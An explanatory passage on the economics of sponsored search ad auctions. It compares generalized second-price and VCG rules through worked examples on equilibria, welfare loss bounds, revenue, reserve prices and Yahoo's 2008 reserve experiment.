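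Every locally envy-free equilibrium maximizes welfare. Take two neighboring slots with weights *x* and *y*, where *x* is larger. The advertiser in the higher slot has value *a* and pays *P* in total, and the one below has value *b* and pays *Q*. Neither prefers the other's place:

*ax* − *P* ≥ *ay* − *Q*

*by* − *Q* ≥ *bx* − *P*

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (*a* − *b*)(*x* − *y*) ≥ 0, so *a* is at least as large as *b*. The same holds for every pair of neighboring ads, so the ads are in order of value. An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees only the first inequality.

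### The highest and lowest bids

The two inequalities also limit what each advertiser can bid. Number the advertisers by slot, so that the one in slot *i* has value *v*ᵢ and bid *b*ᵢ, and slot *i* has weight *x*ᵢ. The advertiser above pays *b*ᵢ for each of its *x*ᵢ₋₁ clicks. Varian rearranges the inequalities into

*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ₋₁ − *x*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ₊₁*x*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ₋₁ ≤ *v*ᵢ₋₁(*x*ᵢ₋₁ − *x*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ₊₁*x*ᵢ.

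The total charge for a slot is the charge for the slot below plus an amount for the extra clicks. The price of each extra click must lie between the values of the advertisers in the two slots. If it were less than the value of the advertiser in the lower slot, that advertiser would want to move up, and if it were more than the value of the advertiser in the higher slot, that advertiser would want to move down.

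The limits follow one at a time from the bottom of the page. In the running example, with advertiser 2's value back at $4, advertiser 3 has no slot, so its bid must lie between its own value of $2 and advertiser 2's value of $4. If it bids $2, advertiser 2's bid must satisfy

$4 × 100 + $2 × 100 ≤ *b*₂ × 200 ≤ $10 × 100 + $2 × 100,

which puts it between $3 and $6. If advertiser 3 bids $4, the upper limit for advertiser 2 rises to $7. Choosing the lowest or the highest bid at every step gives the two extreme equilibria:

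| | Lowest bids | Highest bids |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 3 bids | $2 | $4 |
| Advertiser 2 bids | $3 | $7 |
| Advertiser 1 pays per hour | $600 | $1,400 |
| Advertiser 2 pays per hour | $200 | $400 |
| Revenue per hour | $800 | $1,800 |

Advertiser 1 can bid anything above advertiser 2's bid, because nobody pays advertiser 1's bid.

In the right-hand column, advertisers 2 and 3 bid more than a click is worth to them. Either would lose money if a rival's bid fell between its value and its own bid, because it would then pay that rival's bid for each click. If no advertiser bids above its value, advertiser 3 must bid exactly $2 and advertiser 2 between $3 and $4, and revenue is between $800 and $1,000, with honest bidding producing the $1,000.

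Varian gives a reason to expect the lowest bids. Advertiser 2 makes $200 an hour in the second slot, and it can vary its bid a good deal without changing its slot or its price. Suppose it wants to avoid regretting its bid if it accidentally beats advertiser 1 by a small margin and has to pay roughly what it bid. At $3 a click, it would also make 200 × ($4 − $3) = $200 in the first slot, so $3 is its highest safe bid. The argument for the highest bids is defensive, with advertiser 2 bidding up to the point where advertiser 1 would rather drop down and take its place. Varian finds the first argument more compelling.

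#### The match with VCG

The lowest bids produce the VCG payments of $600 and $200. This happens because, at the lower limit, the charge for each slot is the charge for the slot below plus the extra clicks times the next advertiser's value, and VCG payments are calculated the same way. Edelman and colleagues prove that this equilibrium always exists, and that among locally envy-free equilibria it is the best for every advertiser and the worst for the search engine.

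The payments match but the bids do not. Under VCG advertiser 2 bids $4, and under GSP it bids $3. The lowest equilibrium bid is a weighted average of the advertiser's own value and the bid below:

*b*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ × (1 − *r*) + *b*ᵢ₊₁ × *r*, where *r* = *x*ᵢ ÷ *x*ᵢ₋₁.

When the second slot gets half as many clicks as the first, advertiser 2 bids $3, halfway between $4 and $2. When the second slot gets 199 clicks to the first slot's 200, advertiser 2 bids $2.01. The closer the slots are in clicks, the further below its value an advertiser bids. An advertiser that just misses getting a slot bids its full value, as in a second-price auction.

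When ad quality differs, the same formula applies to scores. If users click on advertiser 2's ad three times as often as on the others, value times quality is 12 for advertiser 2, 10 for advertiser 1 and 2 for advertiser 3. Advertiser 1 then takes the second slot with a bid score of 10 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 6, and advertiser 2 pays $6 ÷ 3 = $2 a click for the first slot, which is its VCG price.

### Reaching equilibrium without knowing rivals' values

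The analysis so far assumes that each advertiser knows what a click is worth to the others. Edelman and colleagues argue that advertisers learn these values over time. In 2006 Yahoo let them see rivals' bids, and Google gave them estimates of the slot and cost that any bid would bring, from which they could infer rivals' bids. Edelman and colleagues' main result shows how bids could reach the equilibrium with the lowest payments even if each advertiser knows only its own value.

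In a hypothetical generalized English auction, a clock shows a price per click that rises from zero, and advertisers drop out one by one. The price at which an advertiser drops out becomes its bid, and the search engine then applies the GSP rule.

In the running example, the first advertiser to leave gets no slot, so while all three remain, each is willing to stay until the price reaches its value. Advertiser 3 therefore leaves at $2. If advertiser 2 leaves next, it gets the second slot at $2 a click and earns $200 an hour. If advertiser 1 leaves next, at a price *p*, advertiser 2 gets the first slot and earns 200 × ($4 − *p*) an hour. These earnings are equal when *p* is $3, so advertiser 2 leaves at $3. Advertiser 1, which would have stayed until $6, gets the first slot at $3 a click.

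In general, when *i* advertisers remain and the last one left at price *b*, an advertiser with value *v* leaves at

*v* − (*x*ᵢ ÷ *x*ᵢ₋₁) × (*v* − *b*).

This is the lowest-bid formula again. Edelman and colleagues prove that it gives the only equilibrium in which the price at which an advertiser drops out changes continuously with its value, and that payments in this equilibrium always equal VCG payments. No advertiser would want to change its behavior even if it learned the other advertisers' values.

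This is still weaker than truthfulness, because it assumes that rivals follow the same formula. Suppose three slots are for sale and three advertisers remain. One of them has reached its leaving price but knows that the other two are about to quit. It should wait a moment longer, because it would then get the first slot at almost the same price, an opportunity that never arises when rivals follow the formula.

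#### Objections to choosing this equilibrium

No search engine has run an auction with a clock. Edelman and colleagues present theirs as an imaginary process that resembles how real bids settle. Norman (2019), in *Evolutionary stability in the generalized second-price auction*, collects objections from critics who find this arbitrary, including experimental evidence from Che, Choi and Kim against the VCG outcome. Cary and colleagues defended that outcome differently, with a process of repeated bid adjustment that converges to VCG payments. Che, Choi and Kim answer that the convergence is not surprising, because each advertiser in that process already bids by the condition that defines the cheapest equilibrium.

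Börgers and colleagues object to the restriction to envy-free equilibria. The argument for it supposes that an advertiser squeezed from below will respond by undercutting, and they don't see why bidders should expect that. The squeeze is a good argument against the kind of misordering in which advertiser 2 had the wrong slot, but a poor one for a minimum level of bids. In the misordered case, advertiser 2 moved down because that was more profitable. With the original values, however, bids of $10, $2.50 and $2 are a Nash equilibrium with the ads in the right order, although advertiser 2 would like the first slot at $2.50 a click. To drive advertiser 1 out, advertiser 2 would have to raise the price above $6, and then it wouldn't want the slot. Revenue in this equilibrium is only $700 an hour, less than under VCG.

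Norman offers a different foundation for locally envy-free equilibria. If the same advertisers meet in every auction, and bidding strategies survive only when they do at least as well as a rival strategy, an advertiser benefits from hurting competitors as well as from helping itself. It will then raise its bid to make the advertiser in the slot above pay more, up to the point where it risks winning that slot at a bad price. The resulting equilibria are locally envy-free if the smallest permitted bid increase is small enough.

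But this logic doesn't select VCG payments. With one slot and two advertisers who value it at $2 and $1, the stable losing bid is $1.50, so the winner pays $1.50 instead of the VCG price of $1. The loser bids more than the slot is worth to it, out of something like spite. Norman's theory therefore supports the claim that the ads end up in the right order but undermines the claim that advertisers pay VCG prices.

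### Testing the theory on Google's prices

Varian tested whether the cost of each extra click rises toward the top of the page in 2,425 Google auctions, as it must in a locally envy-free equilibrium. With the lowest equilibrium bids in the running example, the first 100 clicks cost $2 each and the next 100 cost $4 each. From these prices, an observer could infer that advertiser 1's value is at least $4 and that advertiser 2's is between $2 and $4.

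Many auctions did not fit exactly, so Varian multiplied each ad's quality by a correction factor and looked for the factors closest to 1 that made the costs rise all the way up the page. He adjusted quality because advertisers find it hardest to observe. The average adjustment was 5.8 percent, and very few auctions needed more than 10 percent.

In one of these auctions, the uncorrected figures implied that a click was worth at least 72 cents to the advertiser in the fourth slot, but also at most 30 cents. After the correction, the range was 60 to 61 cents, and the price was 23 cents. For that keyword as a whole, Varian estimates that clicks were worth about a dollar and cost about 50 cents.

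The test shows that Google's prices usually fit the equilibrium pattern roughly, but many kinds of behavior can produce that pattern. Honest bids of $10, $4 and $2 also pass, with extra clicks costing $2 and then $6, so passing doesn't show whether advertisers pay VCG prices or more. Ads in the wrong order can pass too. In the inefficient equilibrium with bids of $7, $2.50 and $2, extra clicks cost $2 and then $3, and an observer would wrongly conclude that a click is worth more to the advertiser on top. The test infers values from the prices, so it has no independent measure of value to compare them with. Varian also doesn't say how large an adjustment arbitrary bids would have needed, so it's hard to judge how demanding a fit of 5.8 percent is.

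### How much welfare the other equilibria can lose

If neither theory nor evidence rules out the inefficient equilibria, it matters how bad they can be. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is efficient.

Without further assumptions, there is no limit to how inefficient an equilibrium can be. Suppose one slot is for sale, advertiser 3 bids $100 and the others bid nothing. Advertiser 3 gets the slot for free, and nobody wants to pay $100 to take it away. Yet the value of a click to advertiser 3 could be arbitrarily close to zero. The same thing can happen in the ordinary second-price auction. It requires advertiser 3 to bid above its value, which can lose money and never gains anything that bidding its value would not. The results below assume that nobody bids above their value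 and that click rates are separable.

Paes Leme and Tardos, in *Pure and Bayes-Nash Price of Anarchy for Generalized Second Price Auction*, gave the first bounds. They start from a simple observation about an advertiser in too low a slot. Let its value be *a* and its slot weight *y*, and let the slot it ought to have, with weight *x*, belong to a rival with value *b*. Its profit is at most *ay*. The rival's bid is at most *b*, so taking the better slot would earn at least *x*(*a* − *b*). In equilibrium this can't be an improvement, so

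*ay* + *bx* ≥ *ax*.

If the second slot gets half the clicks of the first, an advertiser that values a click at $10 can end up below a rival only if the rival's value is at least $5. Two ads can therefore be in the wrong order only if their values are fairly close or their slots get similar numbers of clicks, so little efficiency is lost. In the running example, where advertiser 2's value is $4, every Nash equilibrium without overbidding is efficient.

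The inequality implies a bound of 2. For each advertiser, the value of its own clicks plus the value of the clicks now won in the slot it would have in the welfare-maximizing assignment is at least what its own clicks would be worth in that slot. (This is obvious if the advertiser already has that slot or a better one.) Summed over all advertisers, the left side is twice the actual welfare and the right side is the best possible welfare.

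Paes Leme and Tardos improved the bound to 1.618. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012), in *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, lowered it to 1.282 through a case analysis of the top slot and the few slots most closely linked to it by misplaced ads. So when advertisers know each other's values and choose fixed bids, an equilibrium loses at most 22 percent of the optimal welfare, regardless of the number of slots and advertisers.

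The true worst case is close to this. For two slots it is exactly 1.25, and for three it is 1.259. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Pure Price of Anarchy for Generalized Second Price Auction*, prove that it is also 1.259 for four slots. Scaled to dollars and cut to three slots, their example is:

| Advertiser | Value per click | Bid | Clicks it gets | Price per click | Clicks in the best arrangement |
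|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 | $0 | 94 | $0 | 200 |
| B | $5.30 | $5.30 | 200 | $1.50 | 110 |
| C | $1.50 | $1.50 | 110 | $0 | 94 |

Advertiser A makes $940 from free clicks in the last slot. It would make $935 in the second slot at $1.50 a click and $940 in the first at $5.30, so it gains nothing by moving. Welfare is $2,165 an hour, compared with $2,724 in the best arrangement. The example depends on finely balanced numbers and an advertiser that bids nothing for clicks worth $10, so losses this large are probably rare.

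#### When advertisers don't know their rivals

Caragiannis and colleagues think the assumption of known values is unrealistic. Searches differ in time, place and user history, the competing advertisers change, and the search engine recalculates ad quality each time. An advertiser has to use the same bid in all of these auctions.

Gomes and Sweeney showed that an efficient equilibrium may not exist under private information when advertisers' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose that two slots get almost the same number of clicks. First place then brings hardly any extra clicks but costs more per click. The advertiser with the highest possible value is almost sure to win one of the slots, so it gains by bidding less than a rival with a slightly lower value. Bids therefore can't rise with value over the whole range, and the search engine can't rank the ads efficiently.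 Gomes and Sweeney also found conditions on the slot weights under which an efficient equilibrium exists.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2.927, so equilibrium welfare is at least about 34 percent of the optimum. The bound holds even when values and ad quality are uncertain and correlated with each other, and when some advertisers are better informed than others.

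A simpler version of their proof, with a bound of 4, considers an advertiser that switches to bidding half its value. If it gets its slot in the best assignment, or a better one, it pays at most half its value per click, so its profit is at least half of what the clicks in its best-assignment slot are worth to it. If it misses that slot, the current holder's bid is at least as high, so a click is worth at least that much to the holder. In both cases, the advertiser's equilibrium profit plus the value of the clicks now won in that slot is at least half of what the advertiser would contribute to the best welfare. Summed over all advertisers, total profit plus welfare is at least half of the best welfare. Total profit can't exceed welfare, so welfare is at least a quarter of the best. The argument works under uncertainty because an advertiser needs to know only its own value to bid half of it.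 The tighter bound replaces the half with a random fraction and treats the top slot separately.

The proof doesn't require bids to converge either. If values stay fixed and advertisers adjust their bids so that, in the long run, none would have done better with a fixed bid, average welfare is at least 1/2.310, or about 43 percent, of the maximum possible.

These guarantees are much weaker than VCG's, since honest bidding under VCG achieves optimal welfare in the same model. They bound the worst case and don't estimate GSP's usual loss. They also depend on ranking by score. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that if the search engine ignores ad quality, as Yahoo once did, the possible loss grows with the range of quality among the ads. Finally, the bounds assume that advertisers maximize profit. In *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers*, Deng, Mirrokni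 and colleagues (2023) find that when automated bidders instead maximize the value they win, GSP can lose almost all welfare, while VCG always keeps at least half.

### Why search engines kept GSP

Edelman and colleagues suggest several reasons why Google and Yahoo had not switched from GSP to VCG by 2006, even though VCG is easier for advertisers and gives them the same slots and payments as the cheapest GSP equilibrium. VCG is hard to explain to typical advertising buyers. The effect of a switch on revenue is uncertain, since auctions that should be equivalent in theory produce different results in laboratory experiments. Building and testing a new system also costs money.

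Switching to VCG could itself cost the search engine revenue because advertisers have learned to bid below their values. Suppose the bids in the running example are $10, $3 and $2, the cheapest equilibrium, and the search engine switches before any advertiser changes its bid. Advertiser 1's payment falls from $600 to 100 × $3 + 100 × $2 = $500, and revenue falls from $800 to $700. Revenue returns to $800 only when advertiser 2 raises its bid to $4. But advertiser 2 would get the same slot at the same price with either bid, so it has no pressing reason to raise it. Varian and Harris recall that the need for advertisers to raise their bids was one of Google's reasons for shelving VCG in 2002.

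Varian and Harris report that Google moved its contextual ads to a version of VCG in 2012, and that Facebook was selling its ads by VCG auction by 2014. Google switched partly because contextual ads also compete in exchanges that run ordinary second-price auctions, where honest bidding is optimal. An advertiser that had lowered its bid to suit GSP would have been at a disadvantage there.

VCG also works better than GSP with broad match, which enters a bid on a keyword such as "dog food" in auctions for related searches such as "pet food". A click may be worth different amounts on different searches, but the advertiser can make only one bid. Under VCG it can bid the average value of a click. Under GSP the best bid depends on which slot the ad would win in each auction, and a single bid works well only if the advertisers rank in the same order every time.

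Google kept a second-price format for search ads but did not follow the textbook rule. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, the court heard an email in which Adam Juda, a Google vice president responsible for search ad quality, joked about having to tell advertisers that "we randomly disable you if you don't bid high enough", according to AdExchanger's *The DOJ Wins Its Search Antitrust Case Against Google*. The judge found that Google had raised text ad prices through small auction changes that it rarely announced, according to AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google*.

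Random exclusion of low bidders changes what an advertiser should bid, so equilibrium bids calculated for the standard rule may be wrong for the rule actually in use. It also weakens the argument that search engines kept GSP because advertisers could understand it. In October 2025, AdExchanger (2025) described a campaign by large advertisers and agencies to get Google, Meta and Amazon to disclose which type of auction they run and which fees, discounts and minimum bids affect the final price.

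## Revenue under truthful and non-truthful rules

For the same bids, GSP never collects less than VCG. In the running example, honest bids bring in $1,000 an hour under GSP and $800 under VCG. But advertisers change their bids when the rule changes, so a search engine choosing between the two needs to know what each earns once advertisers have adapted.

### Revenue after the bids adjust

Aggarwal and colleagues work through an example with two slots and three merchants. A click is worth $5.00 to A, $4.80 to B and $1.00 to C, and C always bids $1.00. An ad gets an average of 0.2 clicks per search in the first slot and 0.15 in the second.

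| Rule | A bids | B bids | First slot | Revenue per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful prices, honest bids | $5.00 | $4.80 | A | 54 cents |
| GSP, honest bids | $5.00 | $4.80 | A | 111 cents |
| GSP, after A cuts its bid | $1.10 | $4.80 | B | 37 cents |
| GSP, after B cuts its bid | $5.00 | $2.00 | A | 55 cents |

Honest bids under GSP would bring in more than twice the revenue of the truthful rule, but they aren't an equilibrium. A makes 0.2 × ($5.00 − $4.80) = 4 cents a search in the first slot and would make 0.15 × ($5.00 − $1.00) = 60 cents in the second. If A cuts its bid to $1.10, B gets the first slot at that price, neither gains by changing its bid again, and revenue falls to 37 cents. If B acts first and cuts its bid to $2.00, A makes 60 cents in either slot and stays in the first. B has a reason to cut its bid, because A could otherwise bid just below B's original bid and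 leave B paying almost its full value.

GSP's revenue therefore depends on which merchant moves first. If C bids its value and nobody overbids, GSP earns between about 35 and 55 cents in this example's equilibria, so the truthful auction's 54 cents is near the top of the range. Among locally envy-free equilibria, where nobody wants the slot above at its current price, GSP earns at least 54 cents. The claim that GSP earns at least as much as VCG in equilibrium relies on ruling out equilibria that are not locally envy-free.

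Even among locally envy-free equilibria, revenue can range widely, from $800 to $1,800 an hour in the running example. Varian points out that the range narrows when many advertisers compete for few slots, because neighboring values are then close together. If the three advertisers valued a click at $10.00, $9.80 and $9.60, revenue would range from $2,900 to $2,960 an hour.

Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos (2012), in *On Revenue in the Generalized Second Price Auction*, show that in any Nash equilibrium without overbidding, GSP earns at least half of what VCG would earn from all advertisers except the one with the largest VCG payment. This guarantee is weak when one advertiser supplies most of the revenue. In the running example, the guaranteed revenue is only $100, half of advertiser 2's $200 VCG payment. The worst equilibrium earns about $400, half of VCG's revenue. In it, advertiser 3 bids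 nothing and advertiser 2 bids just over $2 to keep advertiser 3 out.

Lucier and colleagues also show that the GSP equilibrium with the highest revenue puts the ads in the efficient order, and so has the highest welfare, if each step up the page adds at least as many clicks as the step below it. This condition holds when every slot gets the same fraction of the clicks of the slot above.

### The truthful auction that earns the most

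A truthful auction can earn more only by allocating the slots differently. Myerson found the most profitable allocation for a seller that knows the probability distribution of the bidders' values but not the values themselves.

Suppose one advertiser's value per click is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. A search engine that offers clicks at a price of *t* makes a sale with probability 1 − *t*/10, so its expected revenue per click offered is *t* × (1 − *t*/10). That is $2.10 at a price of $3, $2.50 at $5 and $2.10 at $7. The best price is $5, even though the advertiser refuses it half the time.

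For a general distribution, let *F*(*v*) be the probability that the value is below *v*, and *f*(*v*) the density at *v*. If the search engine lowers its price slightly from *v*, it gains buyers whose value is just below *v*, but it also earns less from every buyer it already had. The net gain for each new buyer is

*φ*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) ÷ *f*(*v*).

An advertiser's virtual value is the extra revenue from serving them, minus the discount that serving them forces the seller to give to advertisers with higher values. If values are spread evenly from $0 to $10, an advertiser with value *v* has a virtual value of 2*v* − 10, so the three advertisers in the running example have virtual values of $10, −$2 and −$6.

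Under truthful pricing, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have won a block of clicks for each click in that block. If that bid is *t*, the block earns an average of *t* × (1 − *F*(*t*)) per click. This equals the advertiser's average virtual value, counted as zero when the value is below *t*. If *t* is $4 and the advertiser's value exceeds it with probability 0.6, the block earns $4 × 0.6 = $2.40. Virtual values above the threshold run from −$2 to $10 and average $4, which also gives $4 × 0.6 = $2.40.

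Since this holds for every block, the expected revenue of a truthful auction equals the expected sum of each advertiser's clicks times its virtual value, provided losers pay nothing. Maximizing revenue is therefore the same as maximizing welfare with virtual values in place of values. The search engine sorts advertisers by virtual value and leaves out any whose virtual value is negative.

A distribution is regular if the virtual value never falls as the value rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are regular. If every advertiser's value comes from the same regular distribution, sorting by virtual value puts the ads in the same order as sorting by value. The only change to VCG is then a reserve price, set where the virtual value is zero, which is $5 here.

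With this reserve, the search engine shows only advertiser 1, charges it $5 for each of its 200 clicks, and leaves the second slot empty. The averages in the last two columns are for three advertisers whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10.

| Per hour | Example, no reserve | Example, $5 reserve | Average, no reserve | Average, $5 reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
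| Search engine's revenue | $800 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| Advertisers' profit | $1,600 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Welfare | $2,400 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,750 |

Averaged over possible values, the reserve raises revenue by a quarter and halves the advertisers' profit. But if no advertiser's value reached $5, the page would have no ads and earn nothing. The auction is still truthful, because a reserve works like one more rival bid that no advertiser can influence.

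The reserve formula doesn't include the number of advertisers or the slot weights, so $5 is still the best reserve when many advertisers compete. The reserve matters less then, because rivals' bids usually push the price above it. Ad quality doesn't change the best reserve either, if quality is independent of an advertiser's value per click.

Edelman and Schwarz use the same theory to judge which GSP equilibria are believable. Advertisers who bid repeatedly without knowing each other's values can't pay more on average than the revenue-maximizing auction would collect. With three advertisers and values between $0 and $10, that limit is $1,250 an hour. The locally envy-free equilibrium with the highest bids would earn $1,750 on average, so they would exclude it.

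### When a reserve price isn't enough

Some keywords attract different kinds of advertisers. Hartline and Yan (2010), in *Envy, Truth, and Profit*, give the example of "jaguar", which interests both zoos and car makers. For such keywords, a reserve price alone does not always maximize revenue.

Suppose two advertisers compete for a single click. Each is independently a car maker with probability 1/5 and otherwise a zoo. The click is worth $10 to a car maker and $3 to a zoo. A second-price auction earns $3.28 on average with a reserve of $3 and $3.60 with a reserve of $10. The search engine can earn more by choosing at random among bids from $3 up to but not including $10, while letting a bid of $10 beat them all. Against a zoo, a car maker would then win half the time with a low bid and always with a truthful one, so its truthful price is ½ × $3 + ½ × $10 = $6.50. Average revenue rises to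 $4.40.

Economists call this ironing, because it flattens the part of the virtual value curve that slopes the wrong way. It costs some welfare, because a bidder can lose the draw to a rival with a lower value. (In this example no bidder has a value between $3 and $10, so it costs nothing.)

The search engine may also know in advance which advertisers tend to have high values. Suppose one advertiser's value is uniformly distributed between $0 and $20 and another's between $0 and $10. The first has a virtual value of 2*v* − 20 and a reserve of $10, and the second has 2*v* − 10 and a reserve of $5. If a click is worth $12 to the first and $8 to the second, their virtual values are $4 and $6, so the second wins. The rule favors the weaker bidder so that the stronger one pays more when it wins.

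When each advertiser has its own reserve price, the seller can apply the reserves in two ways, which *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares for auctions of one item. The lazy version picks the highest bidder and then checks that bidder's reserve, while the eager version first removes everyone who bids below their reserve. Suppose advertiser 1 bids $10 against a reserve of $12, and advertiser 2 bids $4 against a reserve of $3. The lazy version sells nothing, and the eager version sells to advertiser 2 for $3. With the same reserves, the eager version always gives at least as much welfare. Lazy reserves are easy to optimize and test, but finding the best eager reserves is NP-complete, and simple tests that change them for part of the traffic can give misleading results.

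#### Squashing

A search engine can also raise revenue by giving ad quality less weight in the ranking, which is called squashing. It raises each ad's quality to a power between 0 and 1, multiplies the result by the bid, and ranks ads by this score. A power of 1 gives the usual score, and a power of 0 ranks by bid alone.

Suppose users click on advertiser 1's ad four times as often as on either of the other two, so it gets 800 clicks an hour in the first slot and 400 in the second. With ordinary scores, advertiser 1 can beat advertiser 2's $4 bid with a bid of $1, and advertiser 3's $2 bid with 50 cents. It pays 400 × $1 + 400 × $0.50 = $600 an hour. If the search engine ranks by the square root of quality, advertiser 1's ranking weight is 2 instead of 4. It now needs to bid $2 to beat advertiser 2 and $1 to beat advertiser 3, so it pays $1,200. The ads stay in the same order, so welfare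 doesn't change, but total revenue rises from $800 to $1,400.

Squashing can also lower both welfare and revenue. Suppose instead that advertiser 2's ad gets three times the clicks of the others. Ordinary scores rank it first, with welfare of $3,400 an hour and revenue of $1,400. Using the square root of quality in the scores ranks advertiser 1 first, which reduces welfare to $3,200 and revenue to about $1,239.

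Squashing is compatible with truthfulness if the search engine fixes the power before it sees the bids. The ranking weights then don't depend on the bids, so the laddered prices of Aggarwal and colleagues apply.

### Yahoo's reserve price experiment

In 2008 Yahoo tested the theory of reserve prices on 461,648 of its search keywords (Ostrovsky and Schwarz 2023, *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*). Yahoo was using GSP at the time, with a reserve of 10 cents a click on every keyword.

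Yahoo first estimated how advertisers' values were distributed for each keyword. It recorded the number of bidders, the average bid and the spread of the bids, leaving out the top bid because the theory doesn't determine it. It then simulated bidding under many possible distributions, assuming the equilibrium that matches VCG payments, and chose the distribution that best reproduced the records. From that distribution it calculated the best reserve for each keyword. The median estimate was 20 cents, a tenth of keywords had estimates of 72 cents or more, and almost 90 percent had estimates above the existing reserve of 10 cents.

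To be cautious, Yahoo moved most reserves only 40, 50 or 60 percent of the way to the estimate. Simulations suggested that going halfway captured most of the gain, while overshooting by the same distance could lose much more. Yahoo randomly assigned new reserves to 438,632 keywords and left 23,016 unchanged. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June with 30 days in August, after the new reserves had taken full effect.

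Pages with new reserve prices showed 0.91 fewer ads on average. Revenue per keyword rose by almost 13 percent relative to the control group, but removing a single control keyword cut this estimate to about 8 percent. Search volume for a keyword can change sharply over a summer, for example when the basketball playoffs end or the Olympics begin, so Ostrovsky and Schwarz held each keyword's volume at its earlier level. The estimated gain was then 2.7 percent, with much less uncertainty.

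| Keywords | Share of revenue | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.7% |
| At least 10 searches a day | 81% | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | −2.2% |
| Estimated best reserve of 20 cents or more | 93% | +3.8% |
| Estimated best reserve under 20 cents | 7% | −9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | 86% | about +2.5% |

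The theory predicts the larger effect on keywords with few advertisers. Some of the losses may come from Yahoo's practice of giving ads with higher quality scores lower reserves per click, to match its usual pricing. When the reserve for a keyword rose only from 10 to 12 cents, some attractive ads ended up with a reserve below the old 10 cents. The theory doesn't call for this discount when quality and value are unrelated, and the discount could be especially costly if advertisers with attractive ads also have high values. For rarely searched keywords, Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that advertisers adjust their bids less carefully or that the estimates are less accurate.

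They conclude that auction theory applies directly in practice. The results support this for large changes to reserves that had been far too low, but not for fine adjustments. A month is also a short time for advertisers to react. Gains can be much larger where a seller starts with no reserve. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment in which reserves raised a large publisher's revenue by 35 percent compared with a reserve of zero. That publisher sold banner-style ads one impression at a time, so the number doesn't apply to search pages.

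### How far GSP can fall short of the best auction

Yahoo's experiment compared GSP auctions that had different reserve prices, and did not include a truthful auction. Lucier and colleagues compare GSP with a truthful auction in theory, for advertisers who each know only their own value and the distribution of the others' values.

Without a reserve, GSP can earn nothing. Suppose three slots get 200, 100 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers have values per click anywhere between $1 and $2. One advertiser bids its value and the others bid zero, so all three get their slots for free. If one of the zero bidders took the top slot, it would gain 100 clicks worth at most $200, but it would pay at least $200 for all 200 clicks. No advertiser can gain by changing its bid, so the bids are an equilibrium with no revenue. VCG would earn $150 an hour on average.

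Lucier and colleagues prove that, with a suitable reserve price, every GSP equilibrium earns at least a sixth of the maximum possible revenue. This holds for any number of slots if the advertisers' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution. They prove it by considering what each advertiser could gain by bidding half its value, as in the argument that limits GSP's welfare losses.

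Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2013), in *Revenue Guarantees in Generalized Second Price Auctions*, raise the revenue guarantee from 17 percent to 21 percent of the maximum. The guarantee is 29 percent for distributions with a monotone hazard rate, a narrower class that includes the uniform, normal and exponential. These guarantees use Myerson's reserve in some cases and, in others, the reserve that earns most from the top slot alone. With only Myerson's reserve, the guarantee for the narrower class is 26 percent.

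These results establish that a reserve prevents the collapse in the example above. Both groups also present them as a partial explanation of why search engines use GSP, but they are poor evidence for that, since VCG with the right reserve earns 100 percent in the same model.

### Pay-your-bid with random ad quality

Overture's pay-your-bid auction produced endless bidding cycles because a bid one cent higher was always enough to win. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz show that this changes if ad quality varies from search to search, as it does when a search engine predicts clicks from the user's location or history. A slightly higher bid then makes the ad only slightly more likely to get the top slot.

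In their basic model, two advertisers who each value a click at $1 compete for two slots. Each ad's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each search after the advertisers have bid. The search engine ranks ads by bid times quality. Suppose the second slot gets 70 percent as many clicks as the first, which they describe as typical.

An advertiser that bids the same as its rival or slightly less expects 0.35 + 0.1 × (its bid ÷ the rival's bid) clicks per search, which is 0.45 when the bids are equal. Raising its bid by 1 percent then brings it 0.001 more clicks, each worth $1 minus the bid, but it also pays 1 percent more for the 0.45 clicks it already gets. The gain equals the added cost when $1 minus the bid is 4.5 times the bid, so both advertisers bid about 18 cents.

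Under GSP, the loser gets the second slot for free. Only 30 percent of the first slot's clicks are ones the second slot wouldn't bring, so each advertiser bids 30 cents. Bids are higher than under pay-your-bid, but the loser pays nothing and the winner pays less than its bid.

| | Pay-your-bid | GSP |
|---|---|---|
| Each advertiser's bid | 18 cents | 30 cents |
| Clicks per search, both slots | 0.9 | 0.9 |
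| Revenue per search | $0.164 | $0.100 |
| Both advertisers' profit per search | $0.736 | $0.800 |

Both rules give the better ad the top slot, so the allocations are identical, but pay-your-bid earns over 60 percent more. The revenue equivalence theorem, which follows from the result that the allocation determines the payments, doesn't apply here because it relies on comparing what an advertiser gets across all the values it might have, and in this model each advertiser has only one possible value.

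Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz explain the difference by supposing that one advertiser's value is below $1 while its rival's bid stays the same. Under pay-your-bid, the advertiser would bid zero if its value were below about 64 cents and take the free clicks in the second slot. Under GSP, it would still bid 30 percent of its value and sometimes win the top slot. An advertiser's profit equals the area under the curve of its clicks against its value. Pay-your-bid gives the advertiser fewer clicks at low values, so its profit at $1 is smaller and the search engine's revenue is higher.

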